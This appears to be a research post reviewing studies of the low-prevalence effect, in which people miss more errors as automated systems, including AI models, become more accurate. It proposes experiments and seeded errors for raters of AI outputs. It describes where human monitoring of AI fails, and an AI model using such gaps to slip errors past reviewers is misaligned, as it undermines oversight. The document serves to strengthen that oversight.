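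The evidence for that is thin, however. At 90% accuracy, each person saw only four errors of each kind, and the rise in missed Ts from 33% to 48% is about twice its standard error. Matzen and colleagues base their conclusion on the false boxes, which people accepted significantly more often at 95% accuracy than at 50%. They saw little or no decline in how often people found unmarked Ts across the whole range of accuracy, though people had trouble finding them at every level.

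People's overall accuracy rose from 87% with the worst model to 97% with the best. But someone who always agreed with the model would have scored 67% with the worst model and just under 97% with the best. Human checking therefore added about 20 percentage points with the worst model and almost nothing with the best.

Three follow-up experiments, with models that were right on 70%, 80% or 90% of pictures, gave mixed results. When every error was a false box, the share people caught fell from 78% to 64% as the model improved, and when every error was an unmarked T, it fell from 48% to 37%. Neither fall was statistically significant. When two thirds of the errors were false boxes, the share of those boxes people caught rose from 58% at the lowest accuracy to 89% at the highest. When two thirds were unmarked Ts, the share of those Ts people caught fell from 46% to 26%.

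Matzen and colleagues suspect that the results differed because the participants did. The main experiment used workers with a record of high-quality work, while the follow-ups were open to other workers, who caught fewer errors at every level. The spread of the scores supports this explanation. If everyone in a group catches either all of the false boxes or none, and the average is 50%, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points. In the last two experiments it was 39 to 49 points, so most people must have caught nearly all of the false boxes or hardly any. The average for a group of about 33 people therefore depends mainly on how many never checked, and chance can easily move that share by 9 percentage points.

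Such people may also account for the effect of a better model. In the groups that saw only false boxes, five people accepted all or nearly all of them when the model was right 70% of the time, and 11 did when it was right 90% of the time. If raters behave the same way, a rising average miss rate could mean that a few more of them have stopped checking, while the rest work as carefully as before.

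### Reliable automation in the cockpit

Aviation psychologists had already studied this problem under the name "complacency", meaning that an operator monitors an automated system too little because it seems to be working. The standard reference is *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people took part in two experiments with a flight simulation. In one experiment, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the gauges and corrected most malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed.

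An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes this task in detail. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The automation always caught 14 of them for some of the 24 participants, leaving two for the person to catch, and always caught nine for others, leaving seven. For the rest, it alternated between the two levels from block to block.

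People with the alternating system caught more than 80% of its failures after the fourth block, while detection stayed low among people whose system never varied. Near the end, the experimenters switched the automation off without warning, leaving people to catch all 16 malfunctions themselves. People who had worked with the constant system then improved, but still caught fewer than those who had worked with the alternating one.

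Among people whose automation had constant reliability, monitoring did not differ significantly between a system that caught 87.5% of malfunctions and one that caught 56.25%. Parasuraman and colleagues called this somewhat surprising. Monitoring did depend on whether reliability changed, perhaps because people form a view of an unchanging system early and then stop revising it. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that rarer failures lead to more misses, although later writers often cite it as evidence that people monitor reliable automation badly. However, it split 24 people across four schedules, or about six per group, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of reliability.

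Whether people had other tasks also mattered. When they had only the gauges to watch, they caught failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. A rater who only checks outputs is more like these people, whereas a programmer who glances at AI-written code between other jobs is more like those who also had to fly.

*The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004) and *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) both report the same two later studies, which give better evidence about reliability itself. People again flew by hand while watching an automated display, and in the second study they had to notice a single failure over three sessions. Systems about as reliable as real ones severely impaired monitoring, and people got worse at monitoring them with experience.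 The decline was greatest when the display took the most thought to read. People who trusted the system more monitored it less well.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### A bad start makes no difference

If people form an early view of an automated system and keep it, they should check an AI more closely when it starts with several mistakes. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was correct. The first three figures were all correct for some workers and all wrong for others. Everyone then saw the same seven figures in random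 order, four of them wrong.

The first three figures made no meaningful difference to how many of the later errors people accepted or how many correct figures they rejected. This is good evidence that three items don't create a lasting first impression. But it is little evidence about rare errors, because more than half of the later figures were wrong in both groups. Over the whole task, 40% of the figures were wrong for one group and 70% for the other, and no current model that people would want to use for this job is wrong that often.

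The kind of error mattered far more. People caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke the written rules for what counts as a company's emissions. A better model could therefore raise the overall miss rate even if raters caught each kind of error as often as before. Suppose a model makes 80 digit errors and 20 rule errors in 1,000 figures. Raters who catch 82% of the digit errors and 31% of the rule errors miss 28% of all errors. If the next model makes only 10 digit errors but still 20 rule errors, the same raters miss 52%.

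### Stated accuracy and rare mismatches

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, changed what people believed about an AI without changing its error rate. In their first experiment, 94 students decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same man, usually with advice from a face-recognition program. The screen gave the program's accuracy as 95% in one block, 70% in another and unknown in a third block. In fact, the same program gave all the advice and was right about 93% of the time.

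The students' overall performance did not differ significantly between the three labels. A high stated accuracy may have made them less critical. In the fitted statistical model, a typical student would overrule about 73% of wrong advice under the 95% label and 79% under the 70% label. But the direct comparison was not significant, and the students saw only three or four pieces of wrong advice in each block, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of trust.

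In the second experiment, 78 people saw blocks in which 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs were mismatches. Nobody told them these percentages or gave them feedback. When mismatches were rare, people leaned towards answering "match", although their overall accuracy did not change significantly. This shift is unexpected if it needs feedback, but the program's advice may have taken the place of feedback, because someone who sees the program answer "match" again and again can work out that mismatches are rare.

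This experiment comes close to the question about raters but does not answer it, because the program's errors never became rarer. It gave wrong advice on 3 of the 40 pairs in every block, however many mismatches there were. The results for mismatches are also erratic. The fitted model implies that people recognised about 87% of them when half the pairs were mismatches, 64% when a tenth were, and 87% when a twentieth were. The last two conditions had only four and two mismatched pairs, and the pairs differed between blocks, so a single hard pair could have caused the drop to 64%.

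### Physicians and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. They classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI that they were told was 96% accurate. Its recommendations were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, then for 60%, 50% and finally none. Half of the participants gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's recommendation.

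The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them made a diagnosis unaided before seeing the AI's recommendation, and those unaided diagnoses stayed about as accurate as before. Only one in eight physicians mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when asked directly about changes. Committing to a diagnosis first did not help, since the physicians who did so were right 52% of the time in the last block, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first.

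The study varied the frequency of errors from 10% to 100%, but it can't isolate the effect of frequency. The blocks always ran from most to least reliable, so fatigue, practice and the history of earlier errors changed along with error frequency. In the last block, the experimenters also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that the system was broken. Each physician saw only one wrong recommendation in the first block, too few to give a useful miss rate for rare errors.

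Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so the physicians' 58% accuracy is also the share of the AI's errors that they caught. They missed 42% of errors even at the highest possible error rate. Their trust in the AI had fallen only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, while their confidence in their own unaided diagnoses had dropped earlier in the session. People who have heard that a system is 96% accurate may take a disagreement with it as evidence that they are wrong.

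### Four things that change when a model improves

When a company replaces its model with a better one, errors usually become rarer, raters trust the model more and put less effort into checking, and the remaining errors may be harder to see. If raters then miss a larger share of errors, any of these changes could be responsible.

| Possible cause | What an experiment should change | What it should hold fixed | Closest study |
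|---|---|---|---|
| Rarer errors | Share of outputs that are wrong | The errors, and what raters hear about the model | Matzen and colleagues |
| Greater trust | The model's stated accuracy, or the name on the output | The outputs | Kokje and colleagues |
| Less effort | Time or work needed to check or correct an output | The outputs, and what raters hear about the model | Beck and colleagues |
| Subtler errors | Kind of error | Share of outputs that are wrong | Beck and colleagues |

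The cleanest way to study trust is to change only who people think made a suggestion. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) had 1,339 Greek teachers review a piece of student work with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The work deserved either 8 or 2, and a list showed which of its five answers were correct, so the teachers could easily work out the fair grade. Some were told that a colleague had suggested the grade, and others that an AI had.

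When the suggested grade was too low, the teachers' own grades were 22% further from the fair one if the suggestion was labeled as coming from an AI. When it was too high, the label made no significant difference. People can therefore correct the same error less because of where they think it came from. Each teacher saw only one error, so the study cannot show whether trust grows as errors become rare.

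The effect of effort is harder to isolate because people choose how much effort to make. Beck and colleagues required some workers to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These workers rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. The requirement made it more work to reject a figure, which is not quite the same as making it more work to check one. An experiment on checking could put the source one click away for some raters and several minutes away for others.

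Records of what people did can also help show why they missed a mistake. In the follow-up experiments by Matzen and colleagues, people who accepted a false box answered faster than those who rejected it, which suggests that they hadn't inspected the letter inside. People who missed an unmarked T took about as long as those who found it, so they had probably searched and failed, and needed help spotting the T rather than a reminder to look. Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer could also separate errors the reviewer never checked from errors it checked but didn't recognize, since every error it missed was in a figure it had not looked up.

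Subtler errors are a confound, because they come from the model and have nothing to do with how often it errs. But trust and effort are probably part of how rarity affects raters, since a rater who meets few errors may come to trust the model and then check less. An experiment that held trust and effort constant would remove that part of the effect. To find out what a lower error rate does to raters in practice, researchers should vary only the error rate and let trust and effort change in response. They can then use further groups to vary the label or how much effort checking takes, and so learn how the effect comes about.

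### From letters to text, code and proofs

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, doubt that findings about older automated aids apply fully to generative AI. Those aids mostly offered a choice between a few answers, whereas a language model may produce pages of text or a whole program. Some of the findings should still apply.

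In the main experiment by Matzen and colleagues, people missed several times as many unmarked Ts as false boxes. A false box shows people where to look, but they have to search the whole picture to find an unmarked T. AI outputs have the same two kinds of error. A summary may contain a false statement or leave out the most important point, and a program may contain a faulty line or lack one that handles an unusual input. Raters can question a statement that is on the page, but they notice an omission only by thinking of what should be there, so they may likewise let through more omissions than false statements.

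Prevalence is less clearly defined for a long output, which a rater can judge claim by claim or as a whole. Suppose one report in five contains a single false claim among 60. Then 20% of reports are wrong, but only 1 claim in 300 is false. If a better model cuts the share of wrong reports to 1%, only 1 claim in 6,000 is false. A rater who judges each claim was looking for a very rare target even before the model improved. Whether the improvement matters for this rater depends on how the miss rate changes at very low prevalence, where search experiments have little data. A rater who judges the whole report at once is more like an observer in a laboratory experiment, for whom 20% and 1% prevalence are very different.

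People in search experiments can also always tell a T from an L if they look closely, whereas a reader may look straight at a false claim and not know it is false. Readers who lack the knowledge to recognize such mistakes would miss them at any prevalence, so a low-prevalence effect could be smaller for difficult material because raters already miss so much. However, text gives clues that a field of letters doesn't. A wrong number in one paragraph may contradict another paragraph, and a false step in a proof may lead to a conclusion the reader knows is absurd.

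Machines can also check code and proofs. A programmer who runs the tests learns about some errors soon after approving the code, and this feedback could make programmers more lenient as models improve. When a computer has verified a formal proof, the reader no longer has to search its steps for errors, but still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. That statement is short, errors in it may be very rare, and a machine can't easily help check it.

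### The experiment nobody has done

No published study appears to have varied the error rate of a language model's outputs at levels such as 1% and 5% and measured what share of the wrong outputs raters approve. Among the nearest studies, Matzen and colleagues tested error rates as low as 5%, but their task used boxes around letters rather than text from a language model. Beck and colleagues used a realistic reading task, but most of the figures that counted contained errors.

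Anthis and colleagues varied the error rate of a generative AI. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five had failed. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents respectively, so people relied slightly less on a tool that failed more often. But the study measured willingness to use the tool and didn't ask anyone to find errors, and its lowest error rate was 10%.

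A decisive experiment would compare raters who see errors in 1%, 5%, 20% or 50% of outputs. After each judgment, half the raters in each group would learn whether they were right, and the other half would get no feedback. To keep the errors equally hard to spot in every group, the researchers would collect outputs containing real mistakes by a language model and prepare a corrected version of each. They could then set the prevalence by choosing which version a rater sees, which would also keep the topics, lengths and styles the same across groups. The instructions would give no figure for the model's accuracy.

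If each rater sees 400 outputs, error rates of 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% correspond to 4, 20, 80 and 200 errors. The fairest comparison would use four test errors, one in each hundred outputs, at the same positions for every rater. The 1% group would see only these errors, while the other groups would see them along with additional errors. Any difference in how many test errors the groups missed would then be due to how frequent errors were overall. Raters within a group should get different sets of four, with the same sets used in every group, so that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual errors.

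Such a study would be large but feasible. Telling a miss rate of 16% from one of 30% takes about 140 independent judgments of wrong outputs per group, for the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. But judgments by the same person are correlated. If that correlation were 0.2, each group would need about 225 judgments, or 56 raters. Eight groups would need about 450 raters, and at two minutes per output the work would take about 6,000 hours in total. Detecting an equally large difference between the effects with and without feedback would take about twice as many raters.

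Raters should say how suspicious each output seems before they approve or reject it, and the software should record reading times and look-ups. If rarity itself makes people miss more errors, the miss rate should rise as errors become rarer, whether or not raters get feedback. If the effect depends on feedback, the miss rate should rise much less without it, and raters who get none may even start to reject more correct outputs as their concept of an error expands. A further group, paid much more for each error they catch, would test whether raters are following a sensible policy. If they are, this group's miss rate should be well below that of raters on ordinary pay when 1% of outputs contain errors.

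## Whether planted targets reduce misses in screening

If people miss targets because targets are rare, planting extra ones among the ordinary items should help. Whoever plants the targets knows where they are, so they can immediately tell observers whether they found one and count how many were missed. Companies that pay people to label data plant items with known answers for similar reasons. Psychologists have tried the idea in simulated searches for weapons and tumours, and many airports use it every day.

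### Bursts of common targets

In 2007, Wolfe and his colleagues tested bursts of common targets in a simulated search of X-rayed bags for guns and knives. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes the design. People practised on 300 bags, half containing a weapon, and then searched 1,000 bags at 2% prevalence without feedback. Among the 1,000, the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 bags, half containing a weapon, and told people after each answer in a burst whether they were right. People's miss rate was no higher for the rare weapons than for the common ones in the bursts. But they gave more false alarms, because the bursts had shifted their criterion and left d′ about the same.

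People searched 400 extra bags to keep up their detection of only 20 weapons in the 1,000 ordinary bags. Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, doubts that airport staff could spare the time.

People also got no feedback on the ordinary bags, and withholding feedback can weaken the low-prevalence effect by itself. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by withholding feedback on ordinary displays throughout. Their 102 students searched for a T among Ls at 10% prevalence, in one block with planted targets and one without. In the planted block, about half of the students saw a burst of 50 extra displays, half of which contained a target. The rest saw 50 extra displays scattered among the 250 ordinary ones, all containing a target. Both groups got feedback on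 the extra displays.

Both groups found more of the ordinary targets in the block with planted ones, and scattering the planted targets worked about as well as showing them in a burst. However, the scattered version contained twice as many planted targets, so each one may have had less effect. Scattering also never takes people away from their work for long, and it lets an employer follow their performance through a shift.

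### Frequent water bottles and rare guns

Wolfe and his colleagues also tried decoys, common targets that observers must report along with the rare ones. When people were looking for tools, a frequent tool helped them find a rare one. But when a water bottle appeared in 44% of displays and a gun in 1%, people missed as many guns as before. As in the other searches with one common and one rare target, misses depended on how often that particular target appeared.

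Becker and colleagues tested how closely a planted target has to match the real one. In their second experiment, 160 people searched for either a T or an O, each appearing in 10% of ordinary displays. The experimenters varied how many of the 50 planted targets were Ts and how many were Os. People improved most at finding a letter when it made up all the planted targets, and less as its share fell. When every planted target was a T, people got no better at finding an O.

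Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that planted targets reduced misses by leading people to look at more of the ordinary targets. The 32 participants found 75.6% of ordinary targets when there were planted targets and 68.0% when there were none. The share they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, while the share they looked at but failed to recognise did not change reliably. In empty displays, they looked at roughly 16 or 17 of the 24 letters in both conditions, but planted targets led them to start with letters that resembled the more frequently planted target. This was a better search order, at least for that kind of target. They did not search for longer, although people in the three experiments without eye tracking did take slightly longer over empty displays, by about a quarter of a second in the first.

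False alarms were too rare in these experiments for Becker and colleagues to calculate d′, but the researchers suggest that planting improved sensitivity because hits rose while false alarms did not. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a change of criterion alone could produce the rise in hits in their fourth experiment, from 69% to 74%, while increasing false alarms only from 1% to about 1.5%. That increase is about as large as the standard error of the false-alarm rate in the first experiment. The eye movements are better evidence of improved sensitivity, since people who look at more of the targets have more information on which to base their decisions.

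The fourth experiment also tested whether feedback on the planted targets matters. Planting helped people find the frequently planted letter with or without feedback, so much of the benefit comes from seeing more targets. Feedback may still help with kinds of target that are seldom planted, because people who miss a planted target and are never told about it have not seen an extra target. Without feedback, people missed about 30% of the planted targets.

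### How long the benefit lasts

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the benefit of a burst fades over a few dozen trials. The 2007 experiment could hardly have shown this. It had ten bursts in 1,000 bags, and each stretch of about 100 ordinary bags contained only two weapons on average, so an observer who began missing more weapons again towards the end of each stretch would still have done reasonably well on average.

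Wolfe's later study of skin lesions seems to conflict with this finding, because a set of images with many melanomas and feedback still affected people's criterion more than two hours later. The two findings are compatible if the benefit fades with new experience rather than with time. A person who searches 50 empty bags learns that targets are rare, but wouldn't learn that from a two-hour break. A burst of targets at the start of a shift would then help only with the first few dozen items. Scattering the targets avoids this problem because people keep seeing them, about once every six displays in the experiment by Becker and colleagues.

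### Fictitious weapons at airports

The idea of planting targets is older than airport security. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to suggestions about radar monitors and industrial inspectors that the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964. The airport version is called threat image projection:

1. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag.
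2. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button.
3. The system immediately shows whether the item was a projection.
4. If it was, the screener inspects the same bag again without it. If not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for explosives.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025) that airports typically project images of threats onto the X-rays of 1% to 4% of bags. In the European Union, screeners who find too few of these planted threats must take extra training, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

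Projected threats are still rare at these rates. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied used a rate of 2.9%, close to the 2% that Wolfe and his colleagues used as their low-prevalence condition. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, by contrast, planted displays raised prevalence from 10% to 25%. The effect of a rise from almost zero to 3% depends on the shape of the prevalence curve. Such a rise would shift the criterion by only about 0.16 standard deviations on the linear slope in the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, but it would help a great deal on the logarithmic curve that Mitroff and Biggs found.

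There is little public evidence about whether projection improves detection. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, and screeners found the work more engaging. But airports that adopt a system early may also train their staff better or buy better machines. Data on screeners' performance with the system are classified, so outside researchers can't easily check.

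There is much better evidence that projection measures detection. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners over four years. For 474 of these screeners, they also had the results of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more projected threats were more likely to catch the real items. An earlier study found a correlation of 0.31 between the two measures in one set of data and none in another. A reasonably reliable score takes about 100 projections, or about 3,400 bags if 2.9% of bags have one. Every screener worked with projection switched on, so these data cannot show how many threats they would have found without it.

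Some projected threats also look false. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. After correcting for how the images were sampled, they found that 34% looked unrealistic. Some items seemed to pass through a solid object such as the heel of a shoe, and others lay where no attacker would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Among threats projected onto loose items in a tray, 65% looked unrealistic, compared with only 8% of those in bags.

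A screener who learns to spot odd-looking images could score well on projected threats and still miss a real bomb. The same three researchers tested this with 83 other screeners in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025). Threats at an odd angle to the items around them were easier to find, but the effect on scores was small. Without such images, the airport's miss rate for projected threats would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

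The choice of images may matter more. At the airport in the four-year study, each of the two libraries held roughly 1,000 images, and at least 60% of them were bombs. If planting helps mainly with the kinds of target that people see planted, as it did with Ts and Os, this airport's screeners would improve more on bombs than on knives. But Ts and Os have almost nothing in common, whereas weapons share some features, so practice with one kind of weapon might carry over to another.

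### Catch trials in place of a second reader

Breast screening already has an expensive remedy for misses. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree. But when Wolfe and his colleagues had pairs of observers search the same images in 2007, each pair missed about as many targets as its better member did alone, because the two tended to miss the same ones. If misses were independent, two readers who each missed 30% of cancers would both miss only 9%.

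A later experiment that Becker and colleagues cite found that a second reader does help. The difficulty of the targets may explain the disagreement. *Errors in visual search* reports that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random but miss some faint targets consistently. A second reader should therefore catch many of the clearly visible targets that the first reader misses, but fewer of the faint ones.

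*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, by Chen and Howe, tested whether showing observers planted targets was a better use of time than having a second observer search each image. In the standard procedure, two observers searched each image at 4% prevalence, and a reviewer settled disagreements. The new procedure used one observer per image and spent the time saved on catch trials, which were extra images that always contained a target and were followed by feedback. Adding about seven catch trials for every ten real images raised prevalence to 44%. Chen and Howe told observers about the catch trials and their purpose, since a hospital could not deceive its radiologists.

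Observers looked for a faint T in visual noise in the first experiment and for a blurred disc resembling a tumour in the second. To get the odds in the table, Chen and Howe resampled their data many times and counted how often each procedure performed better.

| Catch trials compared with two readers | Faint letters | Blurred discs |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a higher hit rate | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Odds of a higher false-alarm rate | 6 to 1 | More than 1,000 to 1 |
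| Odds of a more liberal criterion | 11 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| Odds of a higher d′ | 3 to 1 | 0.85 to 1 |
| Average time before answering "absent" | 22.8 s instead of 13.5 s | 14.9 s instead of 15.2 s |

Catch trials probably increased hits in both experiments. For the discs, they also nearly tripled false alarms, to about 20%, and did not improve d′. For the letters, the evidence of a gain was weak, with odds of only 3 to 1. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

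They compared one reader with catch trials against two readers without them, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of planted targets. If catch trials had no effect, removing the second reader should usually have lowered the hit rate, but it probably rose. However, the procedures also differed in how they confirmed a reported target. With catch trials, a target counted as found if either of two reviewers agreed with the observer. With two readers, a target that only one of them reported counted only if a single reviewer agreed. The more lenient rule could explain some of the extra hits and false alarms. The sample was also small, with 14 observers per experiment, 13 of whom tried both procedures.

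With catch trials, observers searched empty displays for much longer when looking for letters, but not when looking at discs. For the letters, each real image without a target took about 28 seconds of observers' time with catch trials, including its share of the time spent on planted images, and 27 seconds with two readers. For the discs, it took about 22 seconds with catch trials and 30 with two readers. Catch trials therefore took little or no more time overall than two readers, but a clinic using them would have to follow up many more false alarms.

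### False feedback and pledges

If bursts work by changing how often people expect a target, an experimenter might get the same result without planting any. In *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search*, Schwark and colleagues showed people displays with no target and, after 20% of them, falsely said that they had missed one. These people found more of the real targets but also gave more false alarms, because they had become more willing to report a target. They also earned and lost points for their answers, which may have strengthened the effect of the feedback.

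Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, tested feedback without points. Sixty people without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer that the experimenters had added. After each block, one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers but that they were missing about 40%. This group then missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback, but also gave more false alarms and spent longer on healthy images, and d′ did not change significantly. Telling a third group that they were doing slightly better than average had no effect.

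In a second experiment, the bad news covered false alarms as well. People gave more false alarms than the control group and did not miss significantly fewer cancers. This result would be expected if the bad news changed their criterion.

False feedback would be hard to use at work because it relies on deception, and because the people given negative feedback in the first experiment reported the least effort and motivation of the three groups. Planted targets let an employer give honest feedback, but people who miss few of them will not get the discouraging figures that made false feedback work.

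Appeals to motivation had mixed results. Kunar and colleagues had 20 people read that searching for rare targets matters in medicine and security, and sign a pledge to do their best. This group missed fewer letters and had a higher d′ than 20 people who had not signed. The same pledge made no difference in a search of mammograms, perhaps because people already took that task seriously. But a longer text about the harm of missed and mistaken diagnoses did reduce misses in mammograms, with no significant rise in false alarms. The benefit needs confirming, because each group had only 20 people and two similar appeals had such different results.

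Being watched reduces misses only slightly. Miyazaki analysed searches by 97 students who were filmed in one of two sessions. At 2% prevalence, they missed 30.7% of targets when filmed and 33.4% when not. Misses fell by a similar amount at 10% prevalence, so the low-prevalence effect stayed about the same size.

### The item most like a target

A more successful remedy is to ask people to pick the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not a target is there. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* (2022), by Taylor and colleagues, tested this "similarity search" in three experiments with about 40 people each. People showed a strong low-prevalence effect with ordinary instructions and no detectable effect with similarity search.

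The new question removes both thresholds in Wolfe and Van Wert's account, because people can't quit by answering "absent" and don't have to decide whether the evidence for a target is strong enough. But they also pick something in every empty display. If airports used this question, staff would have to decide what to do about a flagged item in every bag.

Gillies and Kosovicheva tried to solve this problem in *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect* by adding a second question. People first clicked on the most T-like shape and then said whether it really was a T. They were less likely to accept a true T when Ts were rare. In short videos of roads, people found the most hazardous spot equally well at either prevalence, but they were also less likely to say that a driver would need to respond when hazards were rare.

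Similarity search therefore corrects the search, but the rarity of targets can still distort the decision as much as before. It would be most useful where someone else makes the decision or where a second test is easy to run.

### What each remedy changes and what it costs

| Remedy | Misses | False alarms | Sensitivity | Main cost besides false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts, bags | Fewer | More | Unchanged | 400 extra bags per 1,000 |
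| Scattered targets, letters | Fewer, for the planted kinds | No clear change | Probably higher | 50 extra displays per 150 to 250 |
| Catch trials, faint letters | Probably fewer | Probably more | Unclear | Longer searches, but no second reader |
| Catch trials, blurred discs | Probably fewer | Nearly three times as many | Unchanged | Extra images, but no second reader |
| False feedback on misses, mammograms | Fewer | More | Unchanged | Deception and longer searches |
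| Pledge, letters | Fewer | No clear change | Higher | A short text to read |
| Text on medical importance, mammograms | Fewer | No clear change | No clear change | A short text to read |
| Filming, pictures of tools | Slightly fewer | No clear change | No clear change | Cameras |
| Similarity search without a yes-or-no question | No low-prevalence effect | A pick in every empty display | Not comparable | A further check of every item |

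The clearest signs of better discrimination come from searches for plain letters. Letters are easy to tell apart up close, so a better search finds more targets and causes hardly any false alarms. In bags, blurred discs and mammograms, harmless objects can look like targets, so the same encouragement to look harder also leads people to report more harmless objects. The text on medical importance is a partial exception, since misses fell without a clear rise in false alarms. The bursts for trained officers and cytologists are also partial exceptions, since they raised d′.

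A remedy that only moves the criterion produces more false alarms for each extra target found as targets become rarer. Suppose it lowers the miss rate of an observer with a d′ of 2 from 30% to 16% and raises the false-alarm rate from 7% to 16%. Among 1,000 items at 2% prevalence, the observer finds about three more targets and gives 88 more false alarms, or roughly 30 for each extra target. At 1% prevalence, there are more than 60 additional false alarms for each extra target. An employer could probably get the same shift more cheaply by asking people to report anything doubtful, so planting targets is worthwhile mainly when it also improves the search or when the employer needs to know the miss rate.

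## What planting known errors would do for raters of AI outputs

Data-labelling companies already plant items with known answers. An employer could likewise mix seeded errors, which are outputs known to be wrong, in with the real ones that raters check. The nearest test of this used medical images. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied people who sort pictures of white blood cells into blasts and normal cells to train an image classifier.

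### When a majority vote makes misses worse

Epping and colleagues first reanalysed an experiment from 2021. Students sorted the pictures without feedback, but the experimenters told them what share were blasts. When 10% of the pictures were blasts, students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average.

Labelling companies often collect several judgments of each item and take the majority answer. Epping and colleagues simulated this by drawing seven students' answers for each picture. The majority usually made fewer mistakes than a single student, but at 10% prevalence it missed even more blasts. If each person spots a target with probability p, a majority of three spots it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. The same reasoning for seven people gives these results:

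| Miss rate of each person | Miss rate of a majority of seven |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3% |
| 35% | 20% |
| 51% | 52% |
| 60% | 71% |
| 90% | Nearly 100% |

The table assumes that all seven people are equally good and make their mistakes independently. In practice, some errors are hard for everyone to catch, so voting would help less in the upper rows and do less harm in the lower ones.

An employer could instead act on fewer votes, because two rejections are strong evidence when every rater is reluctant to reject. Suppose each of seven raters misses 51% of wrong outputs and rejects 5% of correct ones, again independently. If two rejections are enough to flag an output, the group misses only 7% of the errors and flags about 4% of the correct outputs.

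### Known answers among unlabelled pictures

The second study was a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The analysis covers 290 people who each judged at least 200 pictures. Two thirds of the pictures stood in for new, unlabelled ones, and 20% of these were blasts. The other third had known answers, which people saw after each judgment. Blasts made up 20% of the known-answer pictures for half of the groups and 50% for the others. Some groups answered yes or no, while others used a slider to give the probability that a cell was a blast.

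When 20% of the known-answer pictures showed blasts, people missed about 35–40% of the unlabelled blasts and gave false alarms on about 10–15% of the normal cells. When 50% showed blasts, people missed fewer and gave more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer together. The unlabelled pictures were the same in both cases.

The rates in the 20% groups imply a d′ of about 1.5. If the 50% groups had the same d′ and their miss and false-alarm rates were equal, both rates would be about 23%. Among 1,000 unlabelled pictures, misses would fall from about 75 to 46, but false alarms would rise from about 100 to 185.

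The extra blasts raised the prevalence in the whole stream only from 20% to 30%, so people may have responded mainly to the pictures that came with feedback. Only those pictures counted towards the prizes, and anyone who wanted to win should have used the cut-off that suited those pictures, whatever they believed about the rest. The experiment can't separate this incentive from a habit learned through feedback, so seeded errors might have less effect on raters whose pay doesn't depend on them.

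An earlier study of crowd workers also suggests that people learn from the mix of known answers. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) had workers label products in a shopper's search results as matching, not matching, irrelevant or spam. Nearly 83% of the real results were "not matching". The researchers divided 255 workers into five groups and varied the share of known-answer questions whose answer was "not matching" from 8% to 84%. Individual workers recognised 70% of the results that did not match when this share was lowest, compared with 83% when it was highest.

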